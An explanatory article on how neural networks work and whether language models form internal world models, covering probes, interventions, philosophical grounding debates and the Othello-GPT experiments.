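# Whether AI systems can form their own perceptual models of the world, and why their inner workings are hard to interpret

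## How a neural network works and what perception could mean for one

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a very large number of small arithmetic steps. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and so are the systems that label photographs and transcribe speech. Developers train a network on examples until its outputs are good enough, instead of writing its rules themselves, and during training the network acquires internal states that nobody specified. Researchers ask whether those states ever amount to a model of the world, for example whether a network that predicts the moves of a board game represents the board internally. They also ask why this is so hard to find out, given that anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it.

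### Neurons, weights and layers

The basic part of a network is the neuron, or unit. The name is mostly history. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, trace it to a simplified model of the brain cell from the 1940s and add that modern language processing no longer draws on biology. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice of function leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input:

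activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + bias)

Suppose a neuron takes as input a strip of three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and has weights of −0.5, −0.5 and 1 and a bias of 0. A strip that goes from dark to bright (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) gives −0.05 − 0.10 + 0.90 = 0.75. An even strip of any shade, such as 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, gives 0. A strip that goes from bright to dark (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) gives −0.8, which the activation function turns into 0. The neuron is a crude edge detector that is active where the strip brightens towards the right.

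Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of reporting whether exactly one of two switches is on, which a single neuron cannot do but a network with two neurons in a middle layer can. One middle neuron adds up the switches, and the other computes how far that sum exceeds 1. The output neuron then subtracts twice the excess from the sum. When only one switch is on, the middle layer's activations are 1 and 0 whichever switch it is, so they keep what the task needs but not *which* switch is on. All the activations together make up the network's internal state for a given input. An internal state that carries information about something, and that the network uses as information about it, is a representation.

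### Training

The weights in the textbook's switch example are set by hand, but in practice a procedure called gradient descent finds them. Suppose the edge detector starts with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 and a bias of 0, and is trained on two examples: an all-white strip (1, 1, 1), which should give 0, and an edge (0, 0, 1), which should give 1.

On the white strip the neuron gives 2, which is 2 too high. Gradient descent calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. For a single active neuron and a squared error, it multiplies the error by the input on each weight and a small step size, then subtracts the result from that weight. With a step size of 0.1, the weights fall to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8 and the bias to −0.2, and the output on the white strip drops from 2 to 1.2. On the edge the neuron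 now gives 0.6, which is 0.4 too low, so the next step raises the third weight to 0.84 and the bias to −0.16. The weights on the two black pixels don't change because their inputs are zero. After about a hundred rounds, the weights settle at −0.5, −0.5 and 1, with a bias of 0. Training has produced the edge detector described above without anyone entering its weights by hand.

If the third weight starts at 0.5 instead of 1 and nothing else changes, training ends with weights of −0.5, −0.5 and 0.75 and a bias of 0.25. This neuron also gets both examples right, but it outputs 0.25 for an all-black strip, while the earlier neuron outputs 0. The two neurons had the same design, data and goal, yet they ended up with different weights and biases and respond differently to this input, which training never covered.

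Large networks follow the same procedure with far more weights. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, a model mentioned in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), has 405 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on over 15 trillion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next. In the textbook's example, the sequence is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

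The usual design for a language model is the transformer, which turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the current position in the text and from earlier ones, while the feed-forward part, which consists of neurons much like the edge detector, works on each position separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that both parts add their results to a running list of numbers at each position, and that this list is the only channel between one layer and the next. A last step turns the final list into scores for the possible next tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a running list of 4,096 numbers at each position. For a text of a thousand tokens, that makes about 131 million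 numbers, counting the list once per layer and leaving out everything inside the layers.

### What developers design and what they do not

Developers choose the architecture (such as a transformer with a set number of layers), the training data and the objective, which for a language model is initially to predict the next token. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares the developer to a gardener who picks the species, the trellis and the amount of water but cannot say where each branch will go. The code of a GPT-style model fills only a few screens, according to Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, but it doesn't show how the trained weights perform the task. In an interview by Yascha Mounk, *David Bau on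 How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, describes training as strengthening connections when the answer is right and weakening them when it is wrong, billions of times over. He calls what then goes on inside the network a mystery.

A language model is trained to predict tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin point out how much it could learn about subjects such as flowers, arithmetic and authors in the process. A model can better predict how a sentence beginning "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" continues if its internal states group those three words as flowers. Training therefore favours internal states that improve prediction. These may include states that track facts about the world, but a shortcut that works on the training text lowers the error just as well, as the two edge detectors did on their two examples.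 The result sometimes surprises developers. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic reports a small set of internal patterns with a special role in Claude's processing that its staff had neither designed nor programmed.

### Three things "perceive" can mean

People use the word "perceive" for at least three different things, and much of the confusion about machine perception comes from sliding between them.

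In the weakest sense of perception, a system responds differently to different inputs. In a much stronger sense, it has a perceptual model, an internal state that represents the hidden causes of its inputs and changes as new inputs arrive. The causes are hidden because the inputs do not contain them. When someone looks at a cup, only light reaches the eye, and the brain infers the cup from that light. Conscious experience is a separate sense, in which there is something it is like for the system to see the cup.

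A thermostat does little more than respond to temperature. A metal strip bends as the temperature changes and closes a switch. The bend represents the temperature on a lenient definition, but no part of the device represents what caused that temperature, so a match held under it in a freezing house will turn the heating off. A more elaborate controller that estimated how fast the house loses heat, and inferred an open window from a sudden drop in temperature, would have the beginnings of a perceptual model. This suggests that the difference between responding to the world and modelling it is a matter of degree.

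A camera takes in far more than a thermostat, millions of brightness values at a time, and gets no further. Its memory holds a record of the light. Nothing in a plain camera distinguishes a face from a poster of a face, or groups the pixels that belong to a dog, or keeps hold of the dog when it walks behind a tree. So the amount of information in a system is a poor guide to whether it models anything. (A phone that draws boxes around faces runs a neural network on the pixels, and for that network the question is open again.)

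Sleeping people are a difficult but especially instructive case. *Inducing Task-Relevant Responses to Speech in the Sleeping Brain* (Kouider, Andrillon and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which volunteers pressed a button with one hand when they heard the name of an animal and with the other when they heard the name of an object. They were allowed to fall asleep while the words continued, and once they were asleep, they heard a new list of 48 words. Their brains still produced the electrical signal that precedes a hand movement on the correct side. The correct side depended on the word's meaning, and because the words were new, a practised link between a sound and a button cannot explain the result. In a second experiment, volunteers sorted real words from invented ones. After their nap, they recognised the items they had heard while asleep no better than chance (51.2%), compared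 with 81.5% for the items they had heard while awake.

The sleeping brain therefore seems to have tracked something beyond the sound without awareness. This is not certain, because a person who fails to recognise a word may have heard it and forgotten. Sleep is also not a single condition. Türker, Munoz Musat and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli reveal transient periods*, found that napping people could respond accurately to spoken items by frowning or smiling while asleep. Wilf, Ramot and colleagues (2016), in *Diminished Auditory Responses during NREM Sleep*, scanned ten people and found that the brain's response to speech weakens during sleep, more so at higher levels of language processing. Even with those reservations, research on sleep shows that a brain can sort inputs by meaning with little sign of conscious experience.

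A language model trained only on text has no sense organs, but text, like sensory input, has hidden causes. Somebody writes that the key is in the chest, and then that the traveller took the key, because those things happened in a real or imagined situation. If some internal state of the model represents where the key is and changes at the second sentence, the model has a perceptual model of the situation, built from reports. A dispatcher who follows a car chase by radio is in a similar position, except that the dispatcher has seen a car before. Experiments are needed to settle whether any language model has such states, and Scientific American describes early work that found them in networks trained on a text adventure game. The model's fluent answers don't settle the question, because fluency alone is only a very elaborate kind of responsiveness.

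Whether an AI system forms its own perceptual model of the world and whether it has conscious experience are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the other. Moving from "this system represents a cup" to "this system experiences a cup" requires a theory of consciousness, and the theories conflict. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that one theory can count a system as conscious while another counts it as unconscious, and that biological naturalism, which ties consciousness to features of living organisms that are not computations, would exclude every current AI system. Some researchers have listed indicators of consciousness, such as the wide sharing of information within a system. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes explicit, finding an indicator raises the probability of consciousness only if the theories behind it are true and consciousness is a matter of computation.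 Opinions vary widely. AI researchers in a survey cited by *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 70% that they will exist by 2100. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that chatbots already have subjective experience, according to The Indian Express' *AI 'thinking' words it never says* (2026).

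### Why the model has to be found first

Conventional software is easier to interpret because programmers decide where information is stored and give it a name. If a chess program stores the position in a table called "board", a reader of the source code knows that the program represents the board, where it does so and which other parts use the table. A trained network has no such labels. If Gaperon's 4,096 numbers at some position in a text include a record of where the key is, that record could be in one of the numbers or spread over all of them, and the training procedure doesn't record which.

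The numbers inside a neural network are easy to obtain but hard to interpret. Bau contrasts his field with neuroscience, where a study of a handful of neurons in a mouse can take five years; in an artificial network, a researcher can look at billions of signals within minutes. He divides the work of interpretation into two questions, what information the internal state contains and what the network uses it for. Answering the first does not answer the second, because information can be present in a network without affecting its output. Tests for a genuine representation therefore have to distinguish information the network uses from information that is merely present.

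It is hard to tell whether a network has a model of the world because of its opacity, the lack of a description that a person can follow and use to explain or predict what the network does. Reading a neuron's three weights, two negative and one positive, is nearly enough to understand that it detects an edge, but reading 405 billion weights does not explain what a network does. Someone who wants to show that a network has a model of the world must first find it among states that nobody labelled, usually by guessing in advance what it might be a model of. If the guess is wrong, they can miss a model that is there, especially if the network divides up the world in ways that no human would think to look for.

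## When an internal state counts as a model of the world

Suppose a researcher finds an activation in a language model that rises whenever a story puts a key in a chest. The activation might represent where the key is, but it might also respond only to the word "chest", or be a by-product with no effect on what the model writes next. Four criteria help separate these cases: the state must carry information about what it is thought to represent, the network must use that information, the state must be able to be wrong, and it must change as the world changes.

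### The criteria at a storeroom door

Suppose a storeroom has a single door, with a sensor that outputs "in" when somebody enters and "out" when somebody leaves. A controller is meant to keep the light on while anyone is inside, and these signals are its only information about the room. It keeps a count that starts at zero, rises by one at each "in" and falls by one at each "out", and it keeps the light on whenever the count is above zero.

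The count carries information about the room, since anyone who knows it can say how many people are inside, but that alone doesn't make it a model. The wear on the door's hinge also carries information about how many people have come and gone, and in a network with thousands of activations, some will correlate with almost anything a researcher asks about. The count differs from the wear because the light depends on the count, while nothing in the controller depends on the hinge. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, takes a similar example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. If the neurons in a brain differed slightly in colour, the pattern of colours might happen to match something in the person's surroundings, but it would still represent nothing because no process in the brain responds to a neuron's colour.

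The count can also be wrong. If two people squeeze through together and the sensor registers only one, the count will be one too low, which explains why the light later goes off while somebody is still inside. Information, use and the possibility of error are the three criteria that the philosopher J. Harding proposed in 2023, as summarised in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third, on the ground that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. That seems right, since a false count turns off the light only in combination with the rule that connects them. But the error criterion also makes people specify what a state is supposed to be about, because a count can only be too low compared with some particular number.

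The last criterion is that the state keeps step with the world, and a formula makes it exact. Let s be the state of the world and a an event, and let T be the rule by which events change the world, so that T(s, a) is the state of the world afterwards. Inside the system, φ(s) is the internal state that stands for s, and U is the system's own rule for changing its internal state when it receives a. The requirement is

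U(φ(s), a) ≈ φ(T(s, a))

In words, updating the internal state gives nearly the same result as letting the world change and then encoding the outcome. If four people are in the storeroom and another arrives, the left side updates the count from 4 to 5. On the right side, the room goes from four people to five, which is encoded as 5. The two sides agree for every number of people and for both events.

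By comparison, another controller keeps only the last three events and looks them up in an eight-row table that lists whether the light should be on in each case.

| Events so far | People inside | Running count | Last three events |
|---|---|---|---|
| in, in, in, out, out, out | 0 | 0 | out, out, out |
| in, in, in, in, in, out, out, out | 2 | 2 | out, out, out |

Any entry the table has for "out, out, out" is wrong in one of these cases. In fact, no encoding of the number of people satisfies the formula. Suppose some triple of events stands for "two". If a third person enters and somebody then leaves, the room holds two people again, so the triple should be the same as before. The only triple that an "in" followed by an "out" leaves unchanged is "out, in, out". If somebody leaves first and somebody else then enters, the triple should also stay the same, but then it has to be "in, out,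 in", so no single triple can stand for "two".

The table still passes the weaker criteria. Three "in" events in a row mean that at least three people are inside, the controller uses the table to set the light, and the table can be wrong. In a telephone booth with room for one person, it would never be wrong, and someone watching only the light could not tell it from the count. The three stored events are also a perfect model of the recent traffic at the door, because the formula holds exactly if s is the last three events rather than the number of people. So the formula can test whether a state models a particular thing, but the choice of that thing has to come from outside the formula.

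Since U needs only the current internal state and an event, a controller could also run it on events that have not happened yet. It could work out, for instance, that the storeroom would be empty after two more departures. An internal state that supports prediction in this way is a world model. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions, and adds that it need not reproduce the world in full detail. The running count, for example, leaves out who is in the storeroom and what they are doing.

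### Reading a state with a probe

Researchers usually look for something like the running count inside a trained network with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations. In the storeroom example, a researcher would feed the network many sequences of events and record its activations after each event, along with the true number of people. She would then fit weights so that the weighted sum of the activations comes as close as possible to that number, and test the result on sequences not used in the fitting. A probe that computes only weighted sums is called a linear probe. Some researchers use more powerful probes that have a hidden layer.

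A probe can mislead because it is itself trained, and may learn to compute the property instead of finding it in the model's activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this. Hewitt and Liang first trained probes to predict each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on, with 45 labels) from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "dog" might always be label 17, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels were random, a probe could succeed at this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

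The linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer did about as well on the real labels (97.3%) but got 92.8% of the random ones right. Its high score on real parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents them, since it did nearly as well on random labels. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and found that ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but clearly more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0), possibly because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

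The method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word a fixed label, whereas an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the control may be a fairly trivial memorisation exercise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due entirely to the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be transmitted using the activations, which also penalises a probe that needs a lot of effort to extract them. The critics disagree about the right control, but they all accept that accuracy alone is not informative enough.

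In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on more than two million computer-generated poker hands. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, from the network's activations about 80% of the time, and a probe with a hidden layer did so about 98% of the time. They conclude that the network is developing an internal representation of poker hands. However, the input includes the cards, which determine the rank, so the stronger probe may have worked out part of the rank from activations that merely record the cards. Or the network may store the rank in a form that a linear probe can't fully read. The two accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right.

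Even a perfect probe tests only the first criterion. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), probing gives an upper bound on the relevant information a network could use.

### Changing a state with an intervention

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change some activations in the middle of a run and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. If the storeroom controller's count is 1 and a researcher raises it to 3, the light should stay on through the next two departures and go off at the third. Making the same change to an activation that only correlates with the number of people would not affect the light.

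*Language Models as Models of Language* matches three kinds of evidence to Harding's three criteria. A successful probe shows that the information is present. If erasing that information makes the network worse at the task, the network was using it. Researchers have tested this in BERT, a language model, by removing information about whether a noun is singular or plural and measuring how well the model then handled verb agreement. If pushing the activations towards the correct value makes the network better at the task, the state was previously in error.

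One of the best-known interventions involves a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Although they hadn't trained it to classify reviews, they found a single neuron whose activation tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when they held this neuron at a low value and positive text when they held it at a high one.

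A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. A transformer may write the same information into its running list of numbers at several layers, so a change at one layer would leave the other copies intact. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, warn that an effective intervention may have to change several layers together.

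### A definition of a world model

Li and colleagues wrote their paper because they had seen heated arguments about world models in which it was unclear what the parties were arguing about. Their definition turns the practice of probing into an equation:

g(f₁(α(w))) = m(w)

Here w is a state of the world, and α is the observation process that turns it into the network's input. The first part of the network, f₁, turns that input into an internal state, and g is a simple function, such as a linear probe, that reads something off that state. The function m maps the world directly to the feature of interest. For the Amazon reviews, w includes the writers and their moods, α is the writing and collecting of reviews, g picks out one neuron, and m is a human labeller's judgement of the sentiment. If g and m give about the same answer, the internal state contains a model of the writer's sentiment.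 Both functions have to be simple, because otherwise some pair would always satisfy the equation.

That still lets in trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input. Simple counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography and of relations such as gender, so a linear map of cities found inside a language model may already have been in the data. Physical measurements can have the same problem. By a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity is generally enough to reconstruct a system with n dimensions. The storeroom count also fails the condition if the input is the whole list of events, because adding 1 for every "in" and subtracting 1 for every "out" is a weighted sum. The count models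 the room very well, but it is so easy to compute that finding it inside a network would reveal little about what the network had learned.

Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it off the output either. A network that outputs the number of people fails this test, because the number is the output. If the network only controls the light, its output is the same for two people as for five, so the number can't be read off it. Finally, the model is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the predicted way. It need not determine the whole output, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a model inside ChatGPT that does. For general-purpose systems they expect at most *local* world models, which operate only for some kinds of input. They also allow world models to be approximate, and think that many networks may combine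 a world model with rules of thumb.

The definition concerns how a network works, not how well it performs. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in a game of noughts and crosses from a lookup table, and that it would be unhelpful to say it had a model of the game. But they deliberately leave out the effects of actions, so their definition has no counterpart to the update formula. A controller could store the whole list of events and recount it from the beginning each time. Its internal state would always match the room, and it would satisfy their equation, yet it would never update anything, so changing an earlier count from 1 to 3 would not affect later ones.

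In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) ran what amounts to a direct test of the update formula. They studied a transformer trained on random routes through Manhattan, whose errors had led other researchers to deny that it had a coherent map. They first identified a pattern of activations for each of 4,516 intersections. Then they inserted the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a move such as "north", and measured which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets they tested and in the top five for 93.3%. Erasing the network's record of its earlier positions made its current position harder to read, but erasing the earlier moves did not. The network therefore seems to carry its position forward, like the running count, rather than work it out again from the list of moves.

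### Whether the state is about the world or about words

Suppose a network that reads only text has a state that passes every test for a model of where cities are. Some philosophers would still deny that the state is about cities, because the network has only ever dealt with words.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a form of this objection against programs that manipulate symbols by rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his example of a learner who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. Harnad's argument is that a rule-following program has access only to symbols and their relations to each other, and that these relations cannot settle what the symbols stand for, so any meaning in the program's output comes from the people who read it.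 Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same problem arises for language models, although these compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols.

The best reply is that the first premise ignores where the text came from. People write about rain partly because it rains, so patterns in what they write carry information about the weather. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) adds that people, too, are often connected to the things they talk about only through what others have said. Most of us know about quarks and ancient cities this way. However, Williams notes that people also write about things that are absent, false or fictional, and Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a language model's complete dependence on other people's words is a substantial difference. The reply shows only that language models can meet the information criterion, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*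 (2024) cites probing results as evidence that they do. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard meeting this criterion as the easiest part of the problem.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders, well enough to go unnoticed for a while. But because it has never seen a coconut, it has nothing to connect the word "coconut" to.

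The argument in *Climbing towards NLU* starts from the premise that a language model's training data consists of form alone, and it defines meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) also relies on intentions, arguing that language models cannot plausibly have them. Someone could accept both arguments and still believe in internal models of the world. The storeroom controller intends nothing by its light, but its count still tracks the people in the room. A different version of the octopus argument is a stronger objection to internal models. It claims that nothing inside the octopus could be about coconuts, because no coconut ever affected it directly.

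Some philosophers answer that a state can represent something by resembling its structure, as a map does. The relations between the parts of the state match the relations between the parts of the thing. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain are active when the rat is in certain places, and cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the surroundings. Abdou and colleagues (2021), whose work Williams describes, found that text-only language models show some resemblance of this kind. Words for similar colours produce similar activations in these models, and the pattern of similarities matches human colour space to a modest but statistically significant degree. If structural resemblance is enough for representation, the octopus could represent coconuts without ever having encountered one.

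Williams thinks resemblance is not enough, because resemblances are everywhere. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. He also requires that the system use the resemblance and that its success depend on how close the resemblance is. There is some evidence that language models meet the requirement of use. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that a language model, when asked for the capital of Poland, adds a particular list of numbers to its internal state to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same list when the model was about to name China pushed it towards "Beijing". In 37% of cases, however, the addition had no effect.

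Words for similar colours appear in similar sentences, so the statistics of colour words resemble colour space. A model's activations might resemble colour space only because they resemble those statistics.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from 2026, argues for something close to this on the basis of teleosemantics. Teleosemantic theories hold that what a state represents depends on its function, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains as what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. A frog snaps at small dark moving things. Natural selection preserved the habit because those things were usually flies, so on such a theory the frog's internal state represents flies. A language model's equivalent of natural selection is its training. Pre-training, the first phase, keeps whatever helps to predict the next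 token, and the paper concludes that the resulting states represent statistics about which words tend to appear together. In the later phase of fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers and the procedure favours what they prefer, which redirects the states towards human beliefs. On this account, neither phase makes the states represent the world itself. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly argues that a language model gets its connection to the world from the people who rate it.

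Coelho Mollo and Millière give the strongest reply to the point about pre-training. Many different sentences can describe the same situation. "She put the key in the chest" and "the chest now held the key" call for the same expectations about what comes next, and a network that tracks where the key is can handle both with one internal state. Tracking the situation is therefore an efficient way to predict the text, and training may select internal states because they track it. These states can represent the situation even though they ultimately serve prediction, just as a frog's fly detector doesn't represent offspring even though frogs that caught flies had more of them. They make this claim only for limited domains, and their main example is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello.

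Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that raters in fine-tuning often judge whether an answer is true, so the internal states that survive are those that help to produce true answers. This seems less secure, because training rewards what raters believe, even when they are wrong. If most raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will reward "Sydney". The objection is much weaker when a system's success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images and movements as well as language, and in which some internal states survive because they help to choose actions that work.

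The dispute is mainly about what counts as an error. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and, for a short while, hardly anyone hears about it. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" is then wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to produce the most likely next word. He accepts the second description for a model that has only been pre-trained. But he adds that such a model might still find the most likely word using an internal state that matches the real world. For example, if asked to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capital and adjust its answer away from it.

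This can be tested, at least in principle, because the facts and the word statistics sometimes differ. For example, "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, "Canberra". Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit more closely either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the most common pairs of words, and seeing which adjustment improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues (2023) carried out part of a similar test. They pushed two language models' activations away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true latitude and longitude, and the models became markedly worse at naming the city's country. They did not try the corresponding change for word statistics, so their result does not show which structure the models relied on.

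## World models learned from text and game moves

It is hard to tell whether a language model trained on ordinary text represents the world or only statistics about words, because nobody can list all the facts behind the text. The question is easier to study with board games, where the moves determine the exact position, so researchers can compare a network's internal state with the true position after every move.

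### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, played with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player places a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another disc of the player's own colour, and the opponent's discs in that line flip. If four squares in a row are black, white, white and empty, Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. A move that flips nothing is illegal. Because a disc can flip many times in a game, a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which squares.

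Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. The network was small even at the time, with eight layers and a running list of 512 numbers for each move in the sequence. Its input was a list of square names such as E3. There were 60 possible tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. The input did not include the rules, the colours of the discs or the fact that E3 is next to E4. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves.

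After training on the random games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The championship version, trained on far fewer games, had an error rate of 5.17%. Memorising games can't explain this accuracy. Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one particular move of Othello's four possible opening moves, which cut out a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest had an error rate of only 0.02%.

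They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer of the network trained on random games, but still about 26% on the untrained one. The comparison with the untrained network matters because a powerful probe can compute a property by itself, as Hewitt and Liang showed with random labels. Even an untrained network passes on some record of the moves, so if the probes had been working out the board from such a record, they should have done better on the untrained network too.

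To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed the colour of discs encoded in its activations. If the probe read a white disc on E6, for example, they altered the activations at the latest move so that the probe would read a black disc instead. They then let the network compute its next layer and repeated the procedure up to the last layer, because a later layer could restore the original colour. Finally, they compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's most probable moves.

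In 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play, the network made 0.12 errors on average, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. Its original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the same altered boards. Each wrong choice produces one error of each kind, so 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in 17 positions.

A second set of 1,000 positions provides stronger evidence. No sequence of legal moves leads to these boards, so they can't have appeared in the network's training. The network made 0.06 errors on average with the intervention, compared with 2.59 without it. If it had only learned which moves tend to follow which, it would have had no basis for choosing legal moves on these boards. Othello-GPT almost always picked moves that were legal on the impossible board, as one would expect if it applied something like the rules of the game to an internal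 board.

Li and colleagues also changed the squares one at a time to see which ones affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which is consistent with those games being played by people who were trying to win.

### A code for "mine" and "yours"

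The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify squares as black, white or empty. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as empty, occupied by the current player or occupied by the opponent. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained on black, white and empty.

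An example shows why the choice of categories matters so much. Suppose some weighted sum of the activations is +1 when the disc on E6 belongs to the current player and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's turns. To recover the colour, a probe would have to combine this number with whose turn it is, since the disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. A probe with a hidden layer can do that, but a weighted sum can't, for the same reason that a single neuron can't compute whether exactly one of two switches is on.

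The network's categories make sense in hindsight, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, and a network that labels pieces as "mine" and "yours" needs to learn it only once. Li and colleagues had probed for the categories a spectator would use and concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially non-linear. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network.

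Using the categories "mine", "yours" and "empty" also made interventions simpler. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues only had to add the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer. This led to 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change. They could also remove a disc from the internal board by adding the direction for "empty". This led to 0.02 errors per position.

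But the internal board doesn't explain all of the network's moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than a fully correct board, and the board became less accurate towards the end. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a cruder rule about an empty square's surroundings may be enough. Changing the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game (0.112 errors, against 1.988 without the change), so the network seems to use a model of the board alongside shortcuts.

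Othello-GPT clearly meets the criteria of information and use, but it is less clear whether it updates its board. The board that the probes read is nearly always correct after each move. However, Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer that applied each move's flips in sequence would need as many layers as the game has moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it probably works out much of the board afresh each time. An update test would flip a disc, let the game go on for several moves and check whether the disc stayed flipped, but both teams checked only the next move.

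Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later repeated the training with larger networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello moves, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, which have about seven billion parameters each. With the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text didn't help, and with less data, pretrained models often did worse. All seven made more errors when they had to produce two moves in a row, with error rates of 2.8% to 6.2%.

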